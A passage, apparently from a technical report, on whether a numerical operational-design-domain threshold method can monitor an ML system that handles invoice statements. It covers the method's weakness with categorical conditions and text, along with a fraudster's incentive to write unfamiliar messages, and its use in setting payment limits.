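
The mathematics also assumes numerical conditions, so it fits the invoice statement poorly. Invoice amounts, session length and the age of the order data are numerical, but task class and counterparty have no natural distance between their values. Adding conditions makes the method harder to use too. In a test with five conditions, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of the situations outside the domain, although a threshold set from held-back records worked much better.

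To work on text, the method would first have to turn each message into numbers, usually with a neural network that would need its own operational design domain. The numbers for two messages would have to be close only when the messages are similarly safe to act on. "Please pay into our usual account" and "Please pay into our new account" differ by one word, but only the first is routine. The threshold's guarantee also depends on future messages resembling past ones, and a fraudster has an incentive to write something new, or to imitate an ordinary invoice closely enough to fall inside the region.

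The method could still help with the numerical part of the statement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify a domain, but can still set limits on measurable variables of the whole system. A developer could build a region from invoice amount, position in the session and age of the order data, using only payments that the clerk had confirmed as correct. If the region contained many payments of £3,000 after the 25th invoice, the £1,000 limit in the fourth exception might be stricter than necessary. The developer would also know which combinations to test before raising the limit.
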